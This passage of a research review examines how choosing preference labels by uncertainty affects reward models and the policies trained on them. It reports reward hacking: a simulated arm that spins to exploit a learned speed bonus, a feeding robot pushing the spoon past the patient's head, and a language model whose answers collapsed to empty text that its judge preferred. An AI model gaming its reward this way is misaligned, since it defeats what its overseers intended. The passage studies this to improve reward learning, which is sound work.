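*ActiveUltraFeedback*, from 2026, is a much broader comparison. Thirty open-weight language models from 12 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, answered each of about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, a selection rule picked two of the answers, and another language model scored each from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The answer with the higher average was labeled as preferred. After every 64 prompts, *ActiveUltraFeedback* retrained an ensemble of 20 small networks on the labels collected so far.

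The ensemble's average is the predicted score of an answer, and its spread gives a plausible range around that score. Five rules use these ranges. Suppose the ranges for four answers are 3 ± 0.5 for A, 2.5 ± 0.5 for B, 0 ± 2 for C and −2 ± 0.5 for D. The rules then choose as follows:

| Rule | How it picks two answers | Pair it picks here |
|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | The pair with the widest range of plausible preference probabilities | C and D |
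| Double Thompson sampling (DTS) | Draws a plausible score for every answer and takes the highest, then repeats until it has a different answer | A and B |
| MaxMinLCB | The answer with the best worst-case chance against any rival, then its most dangerous rival | A and B |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) | The highest answer in one random draw and the lowest in another | Usually A and D |
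| DeltaUCB | The pair with the highest plausible probability that one answer beats the other | A and D |

InfoMax picks C and D because the chance that people prefer C to D could be from 38% to 99%. For A and D the range is only 98% to 99.8%, so a label on that pair would give the ensemble almost no new information. DRTS and DeltaUCB, the two new rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, still choose A and D. They are based on the *delta learning hypothesis*, which holds that the difference in quality between two answers matters more for training than how good either one is.

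Four simpler methods served as baselines. Random selection took any two answers. The UltraFeedback method, named after the dataset that introduced it, had the judge score four random answers and paired the best with one of the others. MaxMin had the judge score all 30 answers and paired the best with the worst. DeltaQwen always paired an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family, and assumed the larger model's answer was better.

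The experiment then trained two models on each set of pairs, a new reward model and a language model trained with DPO. The reward model was tested on RewardBench 2, and the language model on four downstream tests covering math, instruction following, truthfulness and general answer quality. The last two columns show gains over the starting model, which scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2 and averaged 0.506 on the downstream tests. The quality gap is the difference between the judge's average scores for the preferred and rejected answers.

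| Rule | Answers judged per prompt | Quality gap | Gain on RewardBench 2 | Average downstream gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.96 | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 0.94 | 0.287 | 0.036 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 3.32 | 0.318 | 0.111 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 1.63 | 0.100 | 0.137 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.51 | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| DTS | 2 | 0.27 | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.18 | 0.230 | 0.016 |
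| DRTS | 2 | 2.78 | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.59 | 0.339 | 0.120 |

InfoMax, the purest uncertainty rule, gained 0.297 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.278 for random selection. *ActiveUltraFeedback* treats differences below 0.02 as noise, so the two are tied. Downstream, where the noise threshold is 0.008, InfoMax gained about a third as much as random selection.

The same comparison on three other prompt collections gives a similar picture:

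| Prompts | RewardBench 2: random | RewardBench 2: InfoMax | Downstream: random | InfoMax downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (80,000) | 0.223 | 0.244 | 0.033 | 0.012 |
| UltraFeedback and Skywork combined (140,000) | 0.269 | 0.300 | 0.041 | 0.015 |
| Tulu 3 (272,000) | 0.360 | 0.306 | 0.052 | 0.020 |

Across all four collections, InfoMax's average lead on RewardBench 2 is 0.004, and it trails random selection downstream every time. One reason is that it mostly selected answers from small, older models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* attributes this to the erratic quality of those answers, which keeps the ensemble uncertain about them, whereas the large models' answers are consistently good. Dwaracherla and colleagues had warned about a similar kind of waste.

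DTS, a variant of the rule that did best in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment, did worse than random selection here on both measures. It still selected good answers, with an average score of 4.72 out of 5, but it paired them with other good answers, which leaves little contrast to learn from. The final test in the earlier experiment was to pick the best of many answers from one model, so comparing the top candidates was a sensible use of labels.

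#### One-sixth of the labels

The largest saving came from the rules that select pairs with big quality gaps. DPO training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB produced better models than training on 60,000 pairs from random selection, the UltraFeedback method or the older uncertainty-based rules. The claim that one-sixth of the labels is enough comes from this result.

Reward models benefited less, needing about 40,000 targeted pairs to match the full dataset without active selection, a saving of one-third. Even that saving is uncertain. *ActiveUltraFeedback* tuned the ensemble's settings for each uncertainty-based rule, partly based on RewardBench 2 scores, while random selection had no settings to tune. When it repeated DRTS and DeltaUCB with five random seeds, their average gains on RewardBench 2 were 0.277 and 0.282, almost the same as the 0.278 for random selection in the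 main table. Their downstream gains held up much better, at 0.114 and 0.101.

The training algorithm also matters. IPO and SimPO are alternatives to DPO that also train directly on preference pairs. With SimPO, training on the full random set produced a gain of 0.166, and training on the full DRTS set produced 0.181, a difference about as large as the variation between seeds. With IPO, the gains were 0.123 for random and 0.158 for DRTS. The gap-seeking rules still got close to their best results with fewer pairs, but random selection largely caught up by the end. InfoMax did badly under both algorithms, and with IPO the model's math score fell from 0.758 to almost zero.

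These savings require extra computing. Generating 30 answers to every prompt took about 600 GPU-hours, compared with 32 for the selection loop itself. DRTS also needs weak answers to compare with the good ones. When only the 15 largest models supplied answers, its average downstream gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017.

The labels came from a language model, which agreed with human annotators on 62.7% of comparisons in a separate check. The savings might be larger or smaller with human labelers. The rules chose only which two answers to compare, and every prompt in a collection eventually got a label. If the disambiguating cases depend on unusual prompts, none of these rules could have targeted them.

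### How much of the saving comes from uncertainty?

Only two of these experiments give a clear multiple for the labels saved. The 2.6-fold saving came from a rule that ignored uncertainty. Uncertainty-based rules produced the sixfold saving, but most of it was probably due to the quality gap. In the main results, all four rules with a gap above 1.5 gained more than 0.11 downstream, and all five with a gap below 1 gained less than 0.05. DeltaQwen, which used no ensemble or labels, had the highest downstream gain.

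The ensemble predicts which answers are best and worst. MaxMin has to judge all 30 answers to find them, while DRTS judges only two and does about as well downstream. This saving may come from the predicted scores rather than the uncertainty around them. The ensemble also ran on top of an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, so it could already predict answer quality well before the first new label. Isolating the effect of uncertainty would require a comparison with the plausible ranges set to zero, so that the predicted best answer is always paired with the predicted worst. *ActiveUltraFeedback* tried ranges of one and two standard deviations, but not zero.

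Dwaracherla and colleagues came closest to such a control by including Boltzmann selection, and uncertainty saved many labels in their experiments. The evidence therefore suggests that uncertainty works better when combined with something else, such as a prediction of which answers are good. It does not show that uncertainty is useless for language models.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* also gives theoretical support for this. It shows that choosing pairs only by the size of their uncertainty can waste labels, even when the uncertainty estimates are accurate. A reward model's estimate of how much better one answer is than another can be very imprecise and still leave no doubt about which is better. More labels would narrow that estimate without changing the ranking. The paper's rule subtracts the size of the predicted difference from the uncertainty, so it prioritizes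 pairs where the better answer is still unclear.

The paper's example has d unrelated comparisons, all easy except one near-tie, where the true scores differ by ε. A rule based only on uncertainty spreads its labels over all the comparisons and needs on the order of d/ε² labels. The paper's rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and an ε of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the uncertainty-only rule needs 10,000 labels and the paper's rule needs 200.

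This advice is nearly the opposite of *ActiveUltraFeedback*'s, which is to seek out large differences, because the two papers have different goals. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* aims to rank every pair in a fixed pool correctly, and near-ties are the last pairs to be settled. DPO needs examples that clearly show what makes an answer better, and a near-tie shows very little of this even when the label is right.

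## Are the reward models more accurate on unfamiliar inputs?

Uncertainty-targeted labels sometimes make reward models more accurate on unfamiliar inputs, but few experiments have tested this. The clearest gains are in image classifiers, which label pictures rather than score answers. The one encouraging result for reward models is on news summaries. In one experiment, researchers planted a misleading feature in the training data, and standard uncertainty rules for choosing which examples to label did no better than choosing examples at random.

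Most work on choosing preference labels tests on familiar data. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, for example, randomly splits a set of human choices between chatbot answers into training and test comparisons. Uncertainty sampling lagged behind the paper's own rule early on but eventually came close to it, which is a result about label efficiency. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), which studies reward models that learn from a weaker model's labels, uses a stricter test. It trains on one domain and evaluates on others, using no examples from those other domains for training or tuning. Two results from the previous section come close to such a test, and neither favors targeting. Gleave and Irving's rules gained nothing on news summaries, and the purest uncertainty rule in *ActiveUltraFeedback* tied with random selection on RewardBench 2.

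### Birds on the wrong background

Tamkin and colleagues ran the clearest positive test of the mechanism. They trained an image model, already pretrained on millions of photographs, to tell waterbirds from landbirds, starting with 40 labeled images. They then added 320 labels, five at a time, always choosing the images the classifier was least confident about. This rule needs only one model, so they didn't use an ensemble. The background matched the bird in 95% of the training images but in only half of the test images, so a classifier that looked only at the background would have been right about half the time on the test.

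Targeting beat random labeling by 11 percentage points on average and by about 25 points on the mismatched images. It reached the random baseline's final accuracy with one-fifth of the labels. The gains on three other datasets were smaller:

| Dataset | How the test differs from training | Gain over random labels | Label saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Backgrounds no longer predict the type of bird | 11 points | 5 times fewer |
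| iWildCam | Wildlife cameras in other places, with a different mix of species | 9 points | 1.8 times fewer |
| Treeperson | Trees and buildings no longer predict whether a person is present | 2 points | 1.6 times fewer |
| Amazon reviews | Other reviewers | 1 point | 1.3 times fewer |

There is good evidence that the classifier improved because it found disambiguating cases. It picked mismatched images far more often than their share of the pool would predict, including both landbirds over water and waterbirds over land. When Tamkin and colleagues varied the share of matched backgrounds from 50% to 95%, the advantage of targeting grew as mismatched images became rarer. But on tissue samples and satellite images, which look little like the photographs used in pretraining, targeting did no better than random labeling and sometimes did worse.

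Both methods stopped at 360 labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether random labeling would have caught up. A random sample of that size contains about 18 mismatched images. In a smaller run with 96 labels, targeting reached 85.6% and random labeling 69.9%, a gap of almost 16 points. The gap at 360 labels was 11 points, so the lead might already have been shrinking, although the smaller run also chose images one at a time instead of in fives.

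More random labels would increase the number of mismatched images but leave their share at 5%. If accuracy depends on the number, random labeling would eventually catch up, and targeting would only have saved labels. If accuracy depends on the share, random labeling may never catch up.

### When ordinary labels outnumber the targeted ones

The share seems to matter. In *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Chew and Wang (2026) tested targeting on a version of the same bird dataset and three others, but started with 4,500 labels and added only 500. Choosing the cases the model was least confident about worked well for finding minority cases, where the misleading feature points to the wrong answer. On average, 35.8% of the cases chosen this way were minority cases, compared with 3.6% for random selection.

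Finding these cases often made little difference to the classifier. The table gives accuracy on minority cases after all 5,000 labels. BADGE is a selection rule that combines uncertainty with diversity, and CAML is Chew and Wang's training method.

| Dataset | Random | Least confident | BADGE | Random with CAML | BADGE with CAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes (objects paired with digits) | 25.4% | 40.6% | 40.5% | 29.1% | 54.9% |
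| Waterbirds | 43.8% | 49.6% | 39.1% | 57.8% | 69.0% |
| SpuCo (birds and dogs) | 33.4% | 30.5% | 33.5% | 35.3% | 47.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 40.1% | 40.3% | 40.3% | 49.2% | 62.7% |

With ordinary training, targeting helped clearly only on Dominoes. On CivilComments, the only text dataset, it made no difference.

The gain on mismatched images was only 6 points, probably because the targeted labels were a small part of the training set. On Waterbirds, the first 4,500 labels include about 225 mismatched images. If 35.8% of the next 500 are also mismatched, the total rises to about 400, which is only 8% of the training set and few enough for a network to memorize. In Tamkin and colleagues' experiment, 320 of the 360 labels were targeted, and the gain on mismatched images was about 25 points.

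In Chew and Wang's random baseline, after 5,000 random labels, about 250 of them for mismatched images, the classifier was right on only 43.8% of mismatched test images, which is worse than chance. So a classifier trained on random labels from a skewed pool can still rely on the shortcut at budgets much larger than the one at which Tamkin and colleagues stopped. The two experiments used different networks and training settings, though, so their accuracies aren't directly comparable.

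CAML tries to prevent dilution by keeping the new labels separate. In its simplest form, with θ for the network's parameters and η for the size of a training step, it minimizes

L_old(θ) + L_new(θ − η∇L_old(θ))

The first term is the usual loss on the old labels. The second is the loss on the new labels after one simulated training step on the old ones, so it favors parameters from which training on the old data also helps with the new cases. With CAML, BADGE beat random selection on all four datasets, by 11 to 26 points.

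It is unclear how much of this comes from the simulated step, because the formula also gives each batch of 100 new labels as much weight as the 4,500 original ones, and Chew and Wang did not test that extra weight alone. Either way, the same targeted labels can be nearly useless or very useful depending on how the model trains on them. A developer who adds a few thousand targeted comparisons to a large existing preference dataset is closer to Chew and Wang's situation than to Tamkin and colleagues'.

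### From Reddit posts to news articles

The main positive result for reward models comes from Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*. They used the same human choices between Reddit post summaries as Gleave and Irving, but a larger language model. Their ensemble was a set of small networks on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter model. They also tested it on 2,284 comparisons between news article summaries, none of which were in the candidate pool.

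The news test is out of distribution, but the shift is fairly mild because the texts are different while the task is still to pick the better summary. No one designed the test around a feature that predicts the better summary on Reddit and fails on news, so it can't show directly whether the model dropped a false rule.

Selecting comparisons by information gain alone didn't help on Reddit, as Gleave and Irving had found, but it did help somewhat on news. Melo and colleagues attribute the poor result on Reddit to redundancy. They collected labels in batches of 320, and only about 70% of the posts in a batch chosen by information gain were distinct, with some posts appearing many times in the first batch. Redundancy may not explain Gleave and Irving's result, since they picked each comparison from a fresh random draw of 16, which makes such repeats less likely.

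Melo and colleagues' own rule, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for posts unlike those already chosen:

score = information gain + β × spread of the chosen posts

BAL-PM measures spread using the language model's internal representation of each post, and β sets the size of the bonus for spread. The method needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on Reddit and 68% fewer on news. Removing either the uncertainty term or the spread bonus made it worse, so uncertainty did contribute.

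The difference between the two savings matters more here than their size. If random labeling uses 24,000 labels, these figures imply that BAL-PM matches it with about 16,000 on Reddit and about 7,700 on news. With 16,000 labels, the BAL-PM model is therefore as good as the random-label model on familiar data, but probably better on news, because it caught up there about 8,000 labels earlier. Effective robustness is meant to detect this pattern, and "efficiency only" doesn't predict it.

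There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, if the curve for random selection is nearly flat on news, a tiny improvement in score looks like a large saving in labels. Second, the score is the average log-likelihood of the human choices, not accuracy. Melo and colleagues prefer it because it reflects how strongly people prefer one answer, but it can improve without any change in which summary the model ranks higher. A wrong prediction made with 99% confidence has a log-likelihood of −4.6, while the same mistake at 60% has one of −0.9. A model that only became less overconfident on news would therefore score better, although a policy trained on its rankings might learn the same behavior.

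Melo and colleagues also trained a model on all 92,858 labels, and BAL-PM matched it with 24,000. BAL-PM needed far fewer labels, but the match suggests that random selection would have reached the same level with enough of them.

### Reward models with a planted shortcut

News summaries may not contain a misleading feature, so a more direct test is to plant one. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, did this in six simple grid worlds. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. The recorded agents usually walk to the goal and stop there, so "the water is calm" predicts success almost as well as "the agent is at the goal". In three of the six tasks, the test environment also differs from the training environment. For instance, the goal is in its usual place 90% of the time in training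 but can be anywhere in the test.

Chen and colleagues used a Bayesian neural network, which represents uncertainty as a probability distribution over its weights. They did not measure the reward model's accuracy. Instead, they trained a policy on each learned reward and recorded how much true reward it earned. The averages for the three shifted tasks were:

| Task | Random comparisons | Information gain | IMPEC |
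|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal that can move | 3.51 | 3.60 | 7.21 |
| Pick up a key of any color | 10.60 | 9.93 | 11.52 |
| Go to the correct door | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.67 |

Information gain alone did not help on these tasks, and it wasn't significantly better than random selection on the other three. IMPEC, the paper's method, uses information gain to choose a recording, then uses several preference queries to find its place in a ranked list. If A beats B and B beats C, it adds "A beats C" without another query.

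In a separate test with 25 runs per method, the policy failed in six runs with random comparisons and six with information gain. It failed in four with the ranked list and randomly chosen recordings, and in two with the full method. Targeting may have helped when combined with the ranked list, but a difference of two runs in 25 is weak evidence.

This is the only experiment with a planted shortcut that directly tested a larger random budget. With 900 random comparisons, some runs still learned the wrong goal. With 1,500, the results became about as consistent as IMPEC's. Chen and colleagues describe 1,500 as ten times IMPEC's data, but they count only the 150 comparisons IMPEC started with. IMPEC asked another 150 questions to build the list, so it used about a fifth as many answers. More random labels eventually removed the problem here, which fits "efficiency only".

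Sometimes the most useful comparisons are ones the model is certain about. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) trained language models with DPO on tasks with a known misleading feature. In the hotel task, the better hotel depends on price, distance and star rating. Seven other details, such as the building's age, correlate positively with quality in training and negatively in the test. Moya and colleagues copied the better hotel's profile, replaced those seven details, and added the original and the copy to the training data as a tie. A program can make such pairs without human labels if someone knows which details are irrelevant.

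For the simple models that Moya and colleagues analyze, the correction from a tie is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the difference between the model's scores for the two profiles. This factor is 0 when the scores are equal, 0.10 when they differ by 0.2, and 0.76 when they differ by 2. A tie therefore produces no correction when the model already predicts that people would split evenly. Uncertainty sampling would pick those pairs, so Moya and colleagues instead chose the ties with the largest predicted difference. With 500 ties, this gave 92.1% accuracy on the reversed hotel test, compared with 74.6% for randomly chosen ties. In a similar task where the misleading feature was the number of emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

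The selection rule mainly reduced the number of ties needed. On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones, and the lead narrowed as the number of ties approached the full pool. Adding any ties at all was the more fundamental change. Moya and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that a model can keep relying on a misleading feature even with unlimited preference data, if the data all come from the same distribution.

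### Does pretraining help or hurt?

Two of the findings about pretraining seem to conflict. Tamkin and colleagues found that targeting helped pretrained models but made no difference or did harm without pretraining. Gleave and Irving suspected that shared pretraining had made their ensemble members too similar for disagreement to be useful.

A small example shows how pretraining can help. Suppose a classifier adds a score for the bird to a score for the background, then uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the total into a probability that the bird is a waterbird. A waterbird scores 1.5, a water background 1.2, and a land background -1.2. A waterbird over water totals 2.7, which gives a probability of 94%. A waterbird over land totals 0.3, which gives 57%, so the image is uncertain enough to be selected for labeling. Now suppose the classifier barely recognizes birds, as it might without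 pretraining, so a waterbird scores only 0.2 and the backgrounds score 2.5 and -2.5. The waterbird over water still gets 94%, but the one over land gets 9%. The classifier is confident but wrong about the second image, so that image isn't selected for labeling.

Tamkin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their classifier without pretraining selected more images with water backgrounds, regardless of which bird was in them. Using the network's internal features, a linear classifier correctly identified the combination of bird and background 40% of the time with pretraining and 31% without it, compared with 25% for guessing. The difference is in the expected direction but not very large.

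The bird classifier could use its own confidence because the bird labels had little noise, but preference labels have far more. Melo and colleagues put agreement between labelers at 60% to 75%. Their method did much worse when they replaced information gain with the total uncertainty of the prediction, which includes this noise. A reward model therefore needs an ensemble or something like it, which makes similarity between the members a problem.

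So the two findings are compatible. Pretraining gives every member the features needed to notice a conflict, but it may also lead them all to resolve it in the same way. A better pretrained model doesn't necessarily fix this. Melo and colleagues tried base models with 70 billion and 140 billion parameters, and information gain alone still didn't beat random selection on Reddit. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which studies label selection for DPO, suggests that with strong pretrained models, the candidate answers may already be so varied and relevant that selection adds little.

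Ideally, ensemble members would share their features but weigh them differently, like the two heads of Lee, Yao and Finn's bird classifier. For a reward model, their method would need unlabeled answers in which features such as length and accuracy don't go together, such as long answers that are inaccurate. A developer has to collect those answers before any selection rule can choose among them.

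## Do policies trained on those reward models behave better?

There is little evidence that choosing labels by uncertainty alone makes policies behave better in unfamiliar situations. In some robot simulations, targeting produced policies that walked and ran better, but these gains were on the same tasks that had supplied the labels. When researchers planted misleading cues in the training data, an uncertainty rule alone did no better than random selection. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the purest uncertainty rule led to worse downstream performance than random selection.

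The policy needs its own test because a reward model's accuracy is a weak guide to how the policy will behave. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several studies in which more accurate reward models did not reliably produce stronger language models. In *RewardBench 2*, the lowest-scoring of eight strong reward models produced the best policy, though by a small margin. Training pushes a policy toward whatever scores highest, so the policy can learn to exploit an error that is too rare to affect the reward model's accuracy much.

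A reward model can also pick the right answer for bad reasons. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasoning before picking an answer. Their accuracy only weakly predicted how well the resulting policies performed. A score that also accounted for the reasoning predicted this much better, with a correlation of 0.947 on one benchmark.

### The arm that learned to spin

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues gave their reward models a very large number of labels. For Reacher, a task in which a simulated two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target, they recorded 324 attempts of varying quality and had a program label all 52,326 possible pairs using the true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and did the same for two tasks in which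 a robot assists a patient.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Policy's success with the learned reward | Policy's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The policies failed because the learned reward was wrong, not because they were undertrained. In Reacher, the failing policy scored 45.0 on the learned reward, while the good policy scored only 3.4.

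The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force the arm uses. In the recordings, though, attempts with faster joints happened to do slightly better, and the reward model learned a small bonus for speed. A simplified, made-up version would be

learned reward = −distance + 0.01 × speed

Suppose distances in the recordings range from 0 to 1 and speeds from 0 to 10. The speed bonus is then at most 0.1, so distance decides almost every comparison and the model does well on its test. An arm resting on the target scores 0. But an arm that stays at distance 1 and spins at a speed of 200 scores 1, so a policy that tries spinning will learn to spin faster. The recordings included no speeds that high, so no label penalized them.

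The reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, and went wrong only when the arm folded and then spun. When Tien and colleagues removed the joint angles and speeds from the model's input, the policy performed much better. The feeding robot had a similar problem with a feature that does matter, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned that moving further in that direction was always better. The policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

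More labels raised the policy's success rate much more in feeding than in Reacher. As the number of labels grew from 780 to 52,326, success at feeding rose from 5.7% to 60.3%. In Reacher, the reward model's test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6%, but success rose only from 4% to 10%, and the policy's average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

A larger network didn't reliably help either. In one comparison, Tien and colleagues measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, with 0 meaning the two are equivalent. The larger network's reward was closer on the recordings (0.210 against 0.233) but further away on the policy's own behavior (0.707 against 0.598). Effective robustness is based on the assumption that accuracy usually improves on familiar and unfamiliar data together, but here the two moved in opposite directions.

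They also tried to keep the policy's behavior close to the recordings by training a classifier to recognize behavior unlike the training data and penalizing such behavior in the reward. The policy performed even worse, and apparently learned to exploit the classifier too.

Targeted labels could not have prevented the spinning with this pool, because Tien and colleagues had already labeled every pair in it. The pool contained no examples of a fast-spinning arm, so someone would have had to add one.

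### Fresh labels from the current policy

In a follow-up experiment, Tien and colleagues collected labels on the policy's own behavior. In each round, they recorded ten attempts by the latest policy, labeled every pair that included at least one of them, and trained the reward model and the policy a little further. After 50 rounds, the reward model's test error was still very low, but the policy still performed badly.

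Those labels were on-policy, meaning they covered the current policy's behavior, but they were not chosen for uncertainty, so the result does not show that targeting fails. It is still discouraging, because a targeting loop that draws its pool from the current policy would choose from much the same behavior.

This result is also a bit surprising, because fresh labels on current behavior had stopped the endless Pong rallies in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. One possible explanation is that Tien and colleagues kept training the same policy, which had already learned the bad behavior. If so, the reward may have improved without the policy recovering. The test error and policy performance they report for this experiment are not enough to tell whether this happened.

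A later experiment with language models makes this explanation more plausible. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labeling and training. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model labeled the answers in place of humans. The reward model trained on these labels had only 70 million parameters in the main experiments. Policies trained from the previous round's policy often failed to recover after exploiting an error in the reward. Restarting from the original policy in every round worked best.

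With restarts, fresh labels clearly helped. The first-round policy's true score fell below zero once training had moved it far from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that had moved equally far kept positive scores. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimization remained after the fourth.

The most relevant version discarded old labels and trained each reward model only on the newest 1,000. Its fourth-round reward model had no more training data than the first-round one, yet its policy avoided the collapse. This suggests that the choice of what to label can change which reward a model learns, not just how quickly it learns. But producing the newest answers required all the earlier rounds, so the whole process used about 4,000 labels. Wolf and colleagues did not test a reward model trained on 4,000 labels of the original policy's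 answers, and they did not select any labels by uncertainty.

### Misleading cues in the grid worlds

Confusing Minigrid, a set of six grid-world tasks from Chen and colleagues, addresses the question more directly because it compares selection rules. Every method got 300 comparisons on four tasks and 600 on the two harder ones. Information gain alone had made little difference on the three tasks whose test environment differed from training. On the other three, the environment stayed the same and the misleading cue was the glass of water. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the true reward over five runs.

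| Task | Random comparisons | Information gain | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.90 ± 8.20 | 7.33 ± 9.98 | 18.13 ± 2.15 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.17 ± 6.56 | 5.34 ± 6.75 | 11.78 ± 2.82 |
| Lava | 8.70 ± 12.83 | 13.33 ± 8.35 | 17.65 ± 1.97 |

The spreads are large because each run usually learned either the real goal or the misleading cue. The average of 8.70 on the lava task therefore comes from a mix of good and failed runs, not from consistently mediocre ones. Information gain looks better than random selection on that task and worse on the other two, but none of these differences is statistically significant.

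IMPEC, which combines information gain with a ranked list, had the highest average on all three tasks, but the evidence for its advantage is still fairly weak. The p-value, the probability of an advantage at least this large if the method made no real difference, was 0.08 on the lava task and about 0.1 on the other two. The lowest p-value across all six tasks was 0.01, on the task where the goal can move. But testing six tasks makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance, and a simple correction for that raises 0.01 to 0.06.

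The ranked list lets IMPEC get more comparisons from the same number of answers. On one task, 600 answers gave IMPEC 791 distinct comparisons, while the random baseline had 594. The method depends on consistent answers, since one mistake can put a recording in the wrong place in the list and produce several wrong comparisons. Chen and colleagues kept label noise low.

In the 25-run test, the uncertainty rule reduced IMPEC's failures only from four to two. If the rule had no effect, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about one time in three. If the true failure rates were 8% and 16%, detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 250 runs per method. A version that kept the uncertainty rule and the sorting questions, but left out the comparisons that followed from the ranking, failed three times.

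### Random selection holds up in language models

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues compared targeted and random selection in online DPO, where a language model keeps generating new answers during training and learns from labels on them. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters for harmlessness, helpfulness or general instruction following. The labels came from several judges, including a weak reward model based on DeBERTa, the stronger Skywork reward model, the safety-focused Beaver reward model and three versions of GPT-5. The main measure was the win rate, or how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

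The results cover 27 combinations of task, judge and model, with three runs of each method. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 combinations and targeted selection in 10, but many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Random selection was ahead in all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge. With GPT-5 itself, random selection won 54.7% of the time and targeted selection 49.0%.

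This is a weaker test of uncertainty than it sounds. The rule first chose the prompts with the highest policy entropy, where the model's answers were least predictable. A request for a poem could have high entropy because many different poems are equally good. From those prompts, the rule then took the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward, where the model is most confident about which answer is better. A rule based on disagreement between reward models might well have chosen different pairs.

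Targeting did seem to prevent some collapses, in which a model lost much of its general ability. Oh and colleagues measured this as the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. These are all the combinations in which either method lost more than nine percentage points on average:

| Task | Judge | Model | Random | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | −9.55 | +0.06 |
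| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | −12.35 | −0.39 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | −11.54 | −0.88 |
| Instruction following | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | −10.44 | −0.68 |
| Instruction following | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | −9.44 | −9.50 |
| Instruction following | Skywork | Gemma-2B | −9.63 | −9.40 |
| Instruction following | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | +1.11 | −9.42 |

Random selection had a drop of this size in six combinations and targeted selection in three. These counts are less reliable than they look, because a single run can produce an average drop this large. For Gemma-2B with the Beaver judge, the average and spread are consistent with one run that lost about 30 points and two that lost almost nothing.

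It isn't clear that avoiding a collapse has much to do with reward misgeneralization either. In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver, answers averaged 206 characters at the start, and by step 500 every sampled answer was empty, while the win rate rose above 70%. Empty answers are harmless, and the judge seems to have preferred them. In that case the labels were wrong, and choosing different pairs for the same judge wouldn't correct its preference for empty answers.

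Targeting also took 20.2 times as long as random selection, with one cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model lasting 181 seconds instead of 9. That is a serious drawback when a model supplies the labels almost for free. It would matter much less with human labelers, because Gleave and Irving estimate that each comparison takes five minutes, which is longer than the extra three minutes of computing.

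### What a policy's score says about its reward

A policy can improve without a better reward. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) trained agents on recordings that already included the true reward, so there was no reward model and nothing to label. An ensemble estimated the value of each action, and the agents trained more often on moments where the ensemble disagreed. In a maze where the goal was nearly always in the top-right corner, this active sampling matched the performance of uniform sampling in half the training steps. In a racing game with a misleading cue on the screen, its final score was about 40% higher. With only 70% of the recordings, active sampling still beat uniform sampling on the full set.

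The racing result is more than a gain in efficiency, and it suggests that more data with the same skew might not have helped. But the reward was correct throughout in that experiment. A similar improvement in an experiment with preference labels could come from a better reward or from training the policy on more useful situations.

A policy can also do well even though its reward model is poor. In many experiments, including those of Christiano and colleagues, the policy and the reward model train together. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) shows that a reward model trained this way can fail when used to train a new policy from scratch. The original policy may have learned from a series of changing rewards that the final model no longer reproduces. A fairer test of the reward model is to freeze it and train a new policy on it.

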